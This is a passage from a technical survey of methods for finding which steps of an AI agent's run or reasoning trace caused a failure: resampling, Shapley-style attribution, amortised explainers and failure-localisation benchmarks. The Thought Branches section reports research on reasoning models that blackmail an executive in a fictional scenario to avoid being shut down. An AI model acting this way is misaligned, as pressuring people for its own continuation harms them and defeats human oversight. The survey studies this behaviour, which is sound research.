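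Here m is the set of masked inputs, k is any set of inputs, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of inputs in both. The term for k is its coefficient F(k) if an even number of its inputs are masked, and −F(k) otherwise. SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, changing the masks in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the set. This step comes from error-correcting codes, which locate damaged bits in a message in a similar way.

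The number of masks for n inputs is about C · 2ᵇ · t · log n, where C is the number of groups, 2ᵇ is the number of sums in each group, and t limits the size of the sets. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. With base-2 logarithms, this gives about 25,500 masks for 100 inputs and 38,300 for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs require only 1.5 times as many masks.

In experiments on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% more accurately than methods that give each input a single score. It could detect, for example, that "never" and "fails" express praise when combined. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), also relies on interactions being sparse and aims to use fewer model calls.

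A failure spread across many steps can break this assumption even if the steps don't interact. If 1,000 steps each add a little to the probability of failure, SPEX's 256 sums contain about four non-zero coefficients each on average, so few coefficients can be identified. Adding more sums would solve this, but the number of masks would grow roughly with T log T, as it does for KernelSHAP.

If a failure occurs only when ten steps all keep their recorded actions, the formula has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, and about 60% of them belong to sets of five or more steps. The Möbius transform represents the same failure with a single term, but Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on that transform fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

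Outcome noise also matters more for SPEX on agents than on text. In the 100-step example, each coefficient is 0.004. With one rollout per mask and s² = 0.1, the random error in each of the 256 sums has a standard deviation of 0.02, five times the coefficient. The text experiments didn't have this noise because they measured the model's probabilities directly.

### Grouping the steps of an agent's run

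An agent's run often has natural boundaries. *IMPACT-VLA* defines its players partly by the phases of a robot's behaviour, and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues groups each tool call with its result. A coding agent's run might divide into reading the code, editing it and running the tests.

Such groups can also make the rollouts more realistic. Mei and Lin recommend combining inputs into one player when changing only some of them would produce an invalid forecast. In the earlier refund example, treating the order lookup and the refund as one player would prevent rollouts in which the agent refunds an order that nobody has looked up. But the user could no longer tell which of the two steps was responsible.

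The steps in a group don't have to be next to one another. In the earlier example of a coding agent that edits files without reading them first, grouping by time window would split the 30 edits among many players. The user could instead treat all 30 edits as one player, and remove that player by forcing the agent to read each file first. With s² = 0.1, the user would need about 87 pairs of rollouts to estimate the edits' combined effect of 0.24 in that run with a relative error of 20%.

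## Is it cheaper to resample one step at a time?

The simplest alternative to coalitions is to resample one step and let the agent continue to a new outcome, as Shah's single-step estimator does. The user runs K rollouts that resample step k, then compares their failure rate with that of rollouts that keep step k and resample from step k + 1 onward.

### Cost and precision

Each rollout has to re-execute all the later steps, as *CausalFlow* (2026) notes, so with snapshots a rollout from step k takes T − k + 1 agent steps. Testing every step therefore takes

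$$K\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = \frac{K\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

agent steps. The rollouts that redraw step k + 1 also serve as the comparison for step k, because they keep the first k steps, so the user needs only one set of K rollouts per step. The table gives the totals for K = 100, at the earlier price of $0.11 per model call.

| Steps, T | Rollouts | Agent steps | Price of the model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
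| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 | $600 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 | $56,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 million | $5.5 million |

The number of agent steps grows with T², as it does for coalitions. The precision is also limited. When failure rates are near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two sets of K rollouts extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}}$$

on either side, which is about 0.14 for K = 100. Reducing that to 0.01 takes about 19,000 rollouts per step, or 97 million agent steps at T = 100.

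For the failure spread evenly over 100 steps, single-step resampling needs about 78,000 rollouts per step to reach a relative error of 20%, and permutation sampling needs the same number of walks. Both methods subtract one noisy outcome from another, and the noise is the same whether or not the kept steps are a random selection. Single-step resampling takes about 390 million agent steps, compared with 780 million for permutation sampling, because its rollouts start partway through the episode. Fitting a linear model to random halves took 16 million.

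Testing fewer steps saves much more. In *ReplayRCA*, a model reads a failed run and proposes one step to change and one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. For 62 failed runs, this takes at most 620 continuations per model tested, whereas testing every step of a single 66-step run with K = 100 would take 6,600. Five continuations give only a rough estimate for any one run, but the average over all 62 is more precise. The highest-scoring model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

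### What does the difference measure?

Here p_k is the probability of failure when the first k steps stay as recorded and the agent chooses freely afterward. The score of step k is p_k − p_{k−1}. The probabilities are the coalition values from one permutation walk in which the steps join in the order they happened, so the scores add up to the total effect.

These scores are not Shapley values, because the user uses only one order. In the earlier two-step example, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, while the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.35. Step 2 gets all the credit for the combination because step 1 is already in place when step 2 is added. In the example where 60 of 100 equal errors cause a failure, step 60 gets a score of 1 and the other 99 steps get 0.

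Comparing each redraw with the recorded outcome, as Shah does, gives an effect of 0.8 for step 1 and 0.6 for step 2. These effects add up to more than the total effect of 0.8, because redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2.

The score p_k − p_{k−1} is closely related to the *advantage* of an action in reinforcement learning, which is the expected outcome after that action minus the expected outcome when the policy chooses as usual. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return. If the environment is deterministic and rewards are not discounted, the advantages along an episode add up to the actual return minus the return expected at the start.

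In a random environment, the advantages of the agent's actions don't fully explain the difference between the actual and expected return, because the environment's responses also change the expected return. Pan and Schölkopf call the agent's part skill and the environment's part luck. In a fair lottery, every choice of numbers has the same expected prize, so the winner's choice has an advantage of zero and the win is all luck.

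An agent's tools can also introduce luck. If a search times out at step k and the user keeps that result along with the action, the score includes the effect of the timeout. The user could separate the action's effect from the timeout's by running another set of rollouts that keeps the action but calls the tool again.

Steps that look essential can have an advantage of zero. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from wherever it restarts. Each part of the calculation is necessary, but the model would have done it anyway. The same is true of redundant mistakes. Suppose an agent reveals a password in two separate messages, and would almost always reveal it at least once in a new run. Redrawing from either message leaves the failure rate near 100%, so both messages score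 about zero, even though a rule against sending passwords could prevent the failure.

Habitual mistakes also get low scores. Suppose an action leads to failure 90% of the time, its alternatives lead to failure 10% of the time, and the agent chooses the bad action in 95% of redraws. The failure rate after a redraw is then 86%, so the advantage is only 0.04, even though the action's failure rate is 0.8 higher than that of its alternatives. Du and colleagues prove that, in general, the advantage equals this difference multiplied by the probability of choosing an alternative.

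A user who wants the larger number can resample the step until the agent acts differently, and only then run the remaining steps. Here that takes about 20 draws of one step per rollout, a modest addition when 50 steps remain. It can be harder to decide whether two actions are really different.

### Which sentences of a reasoning trace matter?

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies single-step resampling to reasoning traces, the text that some language models write before answering. Each sentence is a step. There are no tools or files to restore, so the user can restart the model at any step by giving it the text it had written up to that point.

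The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that reached the right answer and one that did not. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of that length requires 14,400 rollouts and about 30 million generated tokens, if each rollout continues from its sentence to the original trace's length.

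They define two measures. *Resampling importance* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the final answers when the model keeps a sentence with the answers when it writes a new one in its place. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. But if the new sentence means the same as the old one, the rollout shows little about whether the sentence mattered. *Counterfactual importance* therefore counts only rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning, as judged by a sentence-similarity model.

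The similarity threshold is the median, so about half of all redrawn sentences qualify. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the difference in rates between 50 rollouts and 100 has a 95% interval of about ±0.17. Some sentences have fewer than ten qualifying rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates for these sentences can be unreliable.

KL divergence is also unreliable for small effects. It is never negative, so random errors do not cancel when averaged over sentences. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each condition, a sentence with no effect gets an average estimated divergence of about 0.01, while a real shift from 50% to 55% has a true divergence of only 0.005. The measure also does not show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely.

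Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier idea, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. A smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. That method can miss a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the interruption stops the model from finishing the calculation.

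In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading for 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. The interruption method missed this turning point.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method without rollouts, in which they blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The sentence-to-sentence effects they found correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is still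 too weak for one method to replace the other.

### When removed content comes back

If one sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write something similar a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a fictional scenario where a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The study used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, again with 100 rollouts per sentence.

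A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds of redrawing it takes until its content no longer reappears. Each round redraws the sentence and looks for its closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, the next round redraws from there. A stricter version of counterfactual importance uses only rollouts in which the content never reappears.

A single redraw made all types of sentence seem about equally important, which understated the relative importance of sentences that planned the blackmail. Under the stricter measure, those sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

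However, the stricter measure selects rollouts by what happens after the redraw. A rollout in which a plan to blackmail never reappears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. Some of the high score for plans must come from this selection. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because inserting self-preservation statements into other traces also had almost no effect.

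The source of the replacement text also affects the result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause. Handwritten sentences and ones from other traces changed the blackmail rate little, but sentences the model produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 11% of its own sentences and about 25% of the others. On mathematics problems, it ignored 32% of its own sentences and 9% of the handwritten ones, so the advantage of the model's own text may depend on the task.

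### Small effects that add up

*Thought Branches* also measures an effect spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 completions for each i. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences, with no single sentence responsible.

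The rise was visible because each point on the curve measures the combined effect of all the sentences so far, as the block totals described earlier do.

To measure small effects, the researchers pooled similar sentences from many traces. They had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and ran one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. The strongest effects they list range from −5.9 to +7.5 percentage points. Some of the smaller ones are hard to interpret. Sentences that called an applicant too senior generally made an interview less likely, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the interview rate by about one point for four of the eight résumés.

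Macar and colleagues name computation as the main limitation of resampling. They suggest concentrating the rollouts on the positions that need them most.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues asked whether a language model can identify important steps just by reading them. They treat each block of text between blank lines as a step, and define its importance as its advantage, where the outcome is whether a completion reaches the same final answer as the original response. They collected 1,800 responses to math problems from each of three Qwen3 models, and a smaller set from one of these models in its longer "thinking" mode.

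They ran 50 rollouts per step, which they describe as a balance between computation and statistical power. With 50 rollouts, a comparison of two neighbouring steps can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near 50%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step. They also excluded the 19% of thinking-mode responses that were longer than 600 steps.

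To detect smaller changes, Du and colleagues assume that the probability of reaching the final answer stays level for a while and then jumps. They use an algorithm to find the jumps and pool all the rollouts from each level stretch into one estimate. A stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect most jumps of 0.1. They call a step *consequential* if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they can trace it to that step alone.

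About 2% of steps were consequential in the smallest model's ordinary responses, and about 0.5% in thinking mode. When the researchers split the rollouts into two halves, 97% to 99% of the steps chosen from one half also met the criterion in the other. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% did, and the percentage was lowest for the thinking-mode responses, which had the most steps.

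The method assumes sudden jumps, so it is unsuitable for failures spread over several steps. In simulations where the change was spread evenly over five steps, the method identified a single consequential step 81% of the time. When every step changed the probability by 0.05, it identified one in only 0.22% of cases. It would therefore either attribute a gradual change to one step or find no consequential step.

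In the real responses, the model in thinking mode arrived at 59% of its wrong answers gradually and 24% suddenly. Without thinking mode, sudden changes were somewhat more common than gradual ones. A change counted as gradual if no single step accounted for half of the rise, so a rise in three or four large steps would also qualify.

The scores also depend on what remains in the prompt. In a separate test of 100 moral questions, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included an expert's opinion, the figure fell to 15%, because the expert's answer was usually the likely one from the start. Macar and colleagues found that hinted reasoning had a gradual effect after they removed the hint, whereas Du and colleagues left the hint in place, so the reasoning added little.

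The language models that judged steps from the text did poorly. Du and colleagues scored the models' rankings by average precision, which would be about 0.02 for a random ranking. The best model scored 0.065. A ranking based on half the rollouts, scored against the other half, reached about 0.6, which is a realistic upper limit given the noise.

Models trained on the measured values did better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct answers. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may come from an easy clue, since the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer.

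## Can a trained model replace the sampling?

Sampling starts again for every explanation. If explaining one decision takes 1,000 coalition evaluations, explaining the next takes another 1,000. *Amortisation* avoids this by training a neural network to output the attributions directly. The user trains the network once, and each later explanation takes a single pass through it.

### Learning the credits

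FastSHAP introduced this approach for single predictions, and Beechey and Şimşek extend it to reinforcement learning in a method called FastSVERL. The players are the d features of one state. For an explanation of behaviour, the network takes a state s and an action a, and outputs a credit for each feature. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{s,a}(S)-v_{s,a}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

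over states that the agent visits, random actions, and coalitions drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that one network has to fit every state instead of fitting new coefficients for each.

Nothing in this loss forces the credits to add up to the total effect, so FastSVERL corrects them afterwards:

$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl[v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr]$$

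If the network gives three features 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total effect is 0.9, each credit rises by 0.1.

Another network can supply the coalition values. Its input is a state with each removed feature replaced by a value that never occurs, and it is trained to predict the policy's probability of the action in the full state. Different states can share the same kept features, and the network gives them all the same output. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of their probabilities, which is how SVERL defines v(S) for behaviour. The same method works for predictions, with the estimated return as the target.

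Outcomes are harder, because v(S) is the return when the agent acts on only the features in S in one state and normally everywhere else. Each pair of a state and a coalition defines a different policy to evaluate. With 8 features and 53 states, there are 2⁸ × 53 = 13,568 policies. FastSVERL replaces them with one *conditioned policy* and one value function, which both take the state to explain and the coalition as extra inputs.

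The value function learns from single transitions, so no coalition needs a complete rollout. If the agent receives a reward r and moves to a new state, the value of the old state should equal r plus the discounted value of the new one. A reward at the end of a long episode therefore affects the values of early states only through many successive updates.

These transitions can come from new runs in which the agent follows the conditioned policy. For each step, the method picks a random state to explain, and the agent acts on partial information only if it is in that state. This could be very rare in a large environment. The alternative is to learn the value of each action from the agent's stored experience, then average those values over the actions the conditioned policy would take. This converged faster in Beechey and Şimşek's test, but it requires stored experience that covers the relevant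 states.

### Accuracy and training cost

Beechey and Şimşek compared outcome explanations with exact values in Mastermind-222, a small code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the coalition values and the Shapley values, so the typical error may be as large as 0.1, which could still obscure a small credit. Networks that learned from approximate coalition values were less accurate than those that learned from exact ones, because errors carried over from one network to the next.

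In Hypercube, a grid world with an adjustable number of dimensions, the training needed to reach a fixed loss grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features made little difference.

In larger versions of Mastermind, however, training took about 2 million updates each time, even as the game grew from 24 features and at least 43 million states to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. A trained agent may visit only a small part of the larger games, which could explain why training took no longer. These experiments covered only behaviour, and computing exact values was not feasible. They show that training settles, but the credits could still be wrong because the loss compares them with another network's estimates.

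Learning the coalition values takes more than half of those updates, so Beechey and Şimşek tried replacing each learned value with a single sample: the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state with the same kept feature values. Training with squared error again teaches the network the average of these samples, so their noise does not bias the result. The same reasoning favours one rollout per coalition. In Mastermind-222, this change halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training on exact values.

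The single-sample method needs states that match on the features a coalition keeps. If a coalition keeps 35 of 36 features, the only match in the agent's records may be the state itself. For outcomes, the equivalent sample would be a complete rollout, which brings back the computation needed to run the environment.

If the agent keeps learning, its explanations have to change with it. Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and the explanation networks together and varied the number of explanation updates per policy update. When the policy changed quickly, errors rose sharply with one or two explanation updates but stayed relatively low with ten or fifty.

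### Features, steps and rare states

FastSVERL can explain all the decisions in a 60-step episode with 60 quick passes. But like any method that explains each decision separately, it cannot show that two steps jointly caused a failure. This limit applies even in Mastermind, where the board displays earlier guesses. In one example, the recent guesses received most of the credit for the next action, but that credit measures how the displayed guesses influenced the action, not whether making them was a good decision.

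Beechey and Şimşek prove that the credits are exact for every state the agent visits if the network is flexible enough and training finds the global optimum. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee exact credits, and errors in rare states are hard to detect. A credit that is wrong by 1 in one of every 10,000 visited states adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error, but an unusual state may be exactly where the agent fails. The correction also makes the credits sum to the right total, so checking the sum won't reveal the error.

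In principle, a network could learn to assign credit to steps in the same way. It would train on rollouts from many episodes, with random steps redrawn. The methods below predict which step caused the failure, so they don't need those rollouts at diagnosis time.

### What counts as the failing step?

Most of these methods use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Each run has one step labelled as the cause of the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a step as a *decisive error* if replacing its action with a correct one, and re-executing the run from there, turns failure into success. The methods try to find the earliest decisive error.

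Taken literally, this definition has the same problem as redrawing one step at a time, because rerunning from the corrected step changes all the later steps too. In the evenly spread 100-step failure, correcting step 1 amounts to starting a new run, which succeeds about 90% of the time. Step 1 would therefore usually count as the decisive error, even though it contributed no more than any other step.

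Annotators evidently don't apply the definition this way, since their labels in the longer runs fall around the 16th turn on average. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, point out that annotators can't obtain a perfect replacement action or regenerate the run. The labels are therefore informed judgements about what would have happened.

### Judges and labelled failures

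A *judge* is a language model that reads the failed run and names a step. It needs no training for the task. According to Yeh and colleagues, even the best reasoning models scored below 15% on Who&When when it appeared. In their own test, choosing a step at random scored 13.7%.

Newer judges do better. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna found the labelled step in 32% of the shorter runs and 19% of the longer ones when it checked the steps in order. CHIEF, which has a model build a causal graph of the run, reached 40% and 24% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the extra analysis makes it slower. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports about 2 seconds per run for a single prompt and 24 seconds for CHIEF, using a 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

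Training on labelled failures is the main alternative to prompting. AgenTracer produces its labels by replaying runs with changed actions and by inserting errors, then uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The replays take a lot of compute, but they happen during training. To diagnose a run, the model only has to read it and write an answer. Jin and colleagues could not run the model because it is not public, so they quote its published scores of 37.3% and 20.7%.

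Their own method, ReCast, passes the run through a frozen language model with 27 billion parameters, without generating text. It averages the model's internal activations over the tokens of each step and measures how far each step is from the average step in successful runs. A small network then processes the whole sequence and ranks the steps. Most of the computation per run is the single pass through the large model.

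ReCast learned from 1,496 labelled failures and 1,044 successes. A majority vote of three judges (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) labelled 1,112 of the failures, and people labelled the rest. ReCast therefore learned largely to predict the labels those judges agree on. The comparison did not include the three judges, so we can't tell whether ReCast is better than they are. The agent runs it learned from also came from the same two agent systems and the same two task collections as Who&When, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar agents.

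### Learning without step labels

Yeh and colleagues' method, OAT, learns only from successful runs. It represents each step by a language model's activations and learns how these normally change over the course of a run. In a failed run, the steps furthest from the expected path get the highest scores. Training used about 100 successful runs. Scoring a run takes 16 milliseconds if the activations are already available, and about a second if the user has to extract them.

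OAT could flag three steps in each Who&When run, and it found the labelled step in 45.1% of runs. One random step is the labelled one 13.7% of the time, so three random steps would include it about 41% of the time. OAT's scores do contain some information, since the labelled step typically ranks above about 76% of the others, but in a 50-step run that would still put it around 13th.

An unusual step can be harmless, and false alarms add up in long runs. OAT can set its threshold to flag 20% of the steps in successful runs. If the normal steps in a failed run look like those in successful runs, a 100-step run would produce about 20 false alarms.

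SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learns from failed runs without knowing which step caused the failure. It finds the main directions in which the steps' activations vary, and gives high scores to steps that align weakly with a selected group of those directions. The obvious symptoms of a failure often appear after its cause, so SOAP passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attends to most. Passing scores back raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the shorter runs and from 33% to 34% on the longer ones. A diagnosis takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

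SOAP does use a few labels. The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset to choose its settings, including the directions and the strength of the attention step. SOAP also processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. If an agent's steps average 500 tokens, only about 16 of them fit, so the attention step cannot link a failure to a mistake 50 steps earlier.

*Progress Advantage*, from Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, needs no new training at all. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reference model and penalises large departures from it. At the optimum of this objective, the trained policy π* and the reference policy satisfy

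$$A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and A is the advantage of the action under the objective used in training. An action that training made less likely gets a negative score. To diagnose a run, the two models each read it once, and the user picks the step with the lowest combined token score.

Oh and colleagues report that this rivals AgenTracer on the longer Who&When runs. However, they assume that training reached the optimum and that the user has the right reference model, neither of which is easy to check with public models. To test how much the reference model matters, they used the method to pick the best of 128 attempts at Sokoban, a puzzle game. It picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference model, but beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points with a related base model. The score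 also reflects what the training objective rewarded, which may differ from what made this particular task fail.

### Comparing the scores

The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled step first. The shorter runs come from an automatically assembled team of agents and the longer ones from a hand-designed team.

| Method | Learns from | Shorter runs | Longer runs | Runs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
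| Random choice | Nothing | 16% | 6% | 124 + 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | No task training | 32% | 19% | 124 + 58 |
| CHIEF | No task training | 40% | 24% | 124 + 58 |
| AgenTracer (published scores) | Labelled failures | 37% | 21% | Not rerun |
| OAT | Successes | 10% | 5% | 124 + 58 |
| ReCast | Labelled failures and successes | 45% | 33% | 124 + 58 |
| OAT, second test | Successes | 17% | 10% | 63 + 29 |
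| ErrorProbe, a judge with a verifier | No task training | 40% | 22% | 63 + 29 |
| SOAP | Failures without step labels | 48% | 34% | 63 + 29 |

SOAP's scores are slightly higher than ReCast's, but they come from random halves of the data, averaged over three splits. OAT's scores differ by 5 to 7 points between the two tests, so a gap of one or two points between SOAP and ReCast means little. Even within one test, ReCast's lead over CHIEF on the longer runs is only about five runs out of 58.

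Giving a method the task's correct answer can also change its score. On another benchmark, CORRECT-Error, a step-by-step judge improved from 31% to 52% when it had the answer. The SOAP, ErrorProbe and second OAT scores in the table are from tests without the answer.

ReCast scored 91% on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. But the benchmark's runs average only 6 steps, a random choice scores 26%, and ReCast was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Who&When Pro also creates its failures artificially, by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the run if it then fails. This makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

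### Does accuracy fall in longer runs?

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* gives the average run length in each dataset, though the papers don't plot accuracy against length. TraceElephant, another benchmark in the table, uses the same two agent systems as Who&When.

| Dataset | Average turns | SOAP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | 9 | 48% |
| CORRECT-Error | 10 | 62% |
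| TraceElephant, assembled teams | 21 | 36% |
| TraceElephant, hand-designed team | 29 | 23% |
| Who&When, longer runs | 52 | 34% |

Accuracy is lower on the three datasets with longer runs, but it does not fall steadily with length. The last two rows come from the same agent system, and SOAP did better on the dataset with longer runs. Random guessing also succeeds less often on longer runs, so a lower score can be a larger improvement over chance. Few of these runs are close to 1,000 steps, and the longest in Who&When has 130 turns.

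### Failures without a decisive step

Like the one by Chen and colleagues, the benchmarks in these tables label only one culprit per run, so they cannot test whether a method recognises a failure spread across several culprits.

Yeh and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a step contributes to the failure if it was wrong given what came before, nobody corrected it later, and it helped cause the failure. Correcting that step alone doesn't have to save the run, so several steps can qualify. They used this definition to label 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. With its adjustable threshold, OAT reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.435, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4o. With three flagged steps per run, it scored 0.420, barely above the 0.411 of Isolation Forest, an older method that evaluates each step separately.

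The results also suggest that most runs had only one or two labelled steps. A step chosen at random was a labelled one in 28.4% of runs, and it accounted for 24.6% of a run's labelled steps on average. If runs typically had ten labelled steps, the second figure would have been about 3%. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures with dozens of causes. Even a correct list of the steps that caused a failure would not show whether a step raised the probability of failure by 0.3 or 0.003.

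### Predictions as a shortlist

A trained model can diagnose a failed run in seconds without a working copy of the environment. This makes it practical to diagnose every failed run, which sampling can't do when 100-step episodes need thousands of rollouts. But these models mostly predict which step an annotator would blame or which step looks abnormal. These predictions can be consistently wrong, and running the model again will not reveal the bias.

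A user could run rollouts to test only the steps the model ranks highest. ReCast's top five steps included the labelled one in 78% of TraceElephant's runs by assembled teams, although many of those runs are so short that five random steps would often include it too. For a 100-step run, testing five steps with 100 rollouts on each side of the comparison takes about 1,000 rollouts. If these start from snapshots halfway through the run on average, the model calls would cost about $5,500 at the earlier price, compared with $56,000 for testing every step. But if none of the five has a clear effect, the user won't know whether the shortlist missed the step that caused the failure or no single step caused it.
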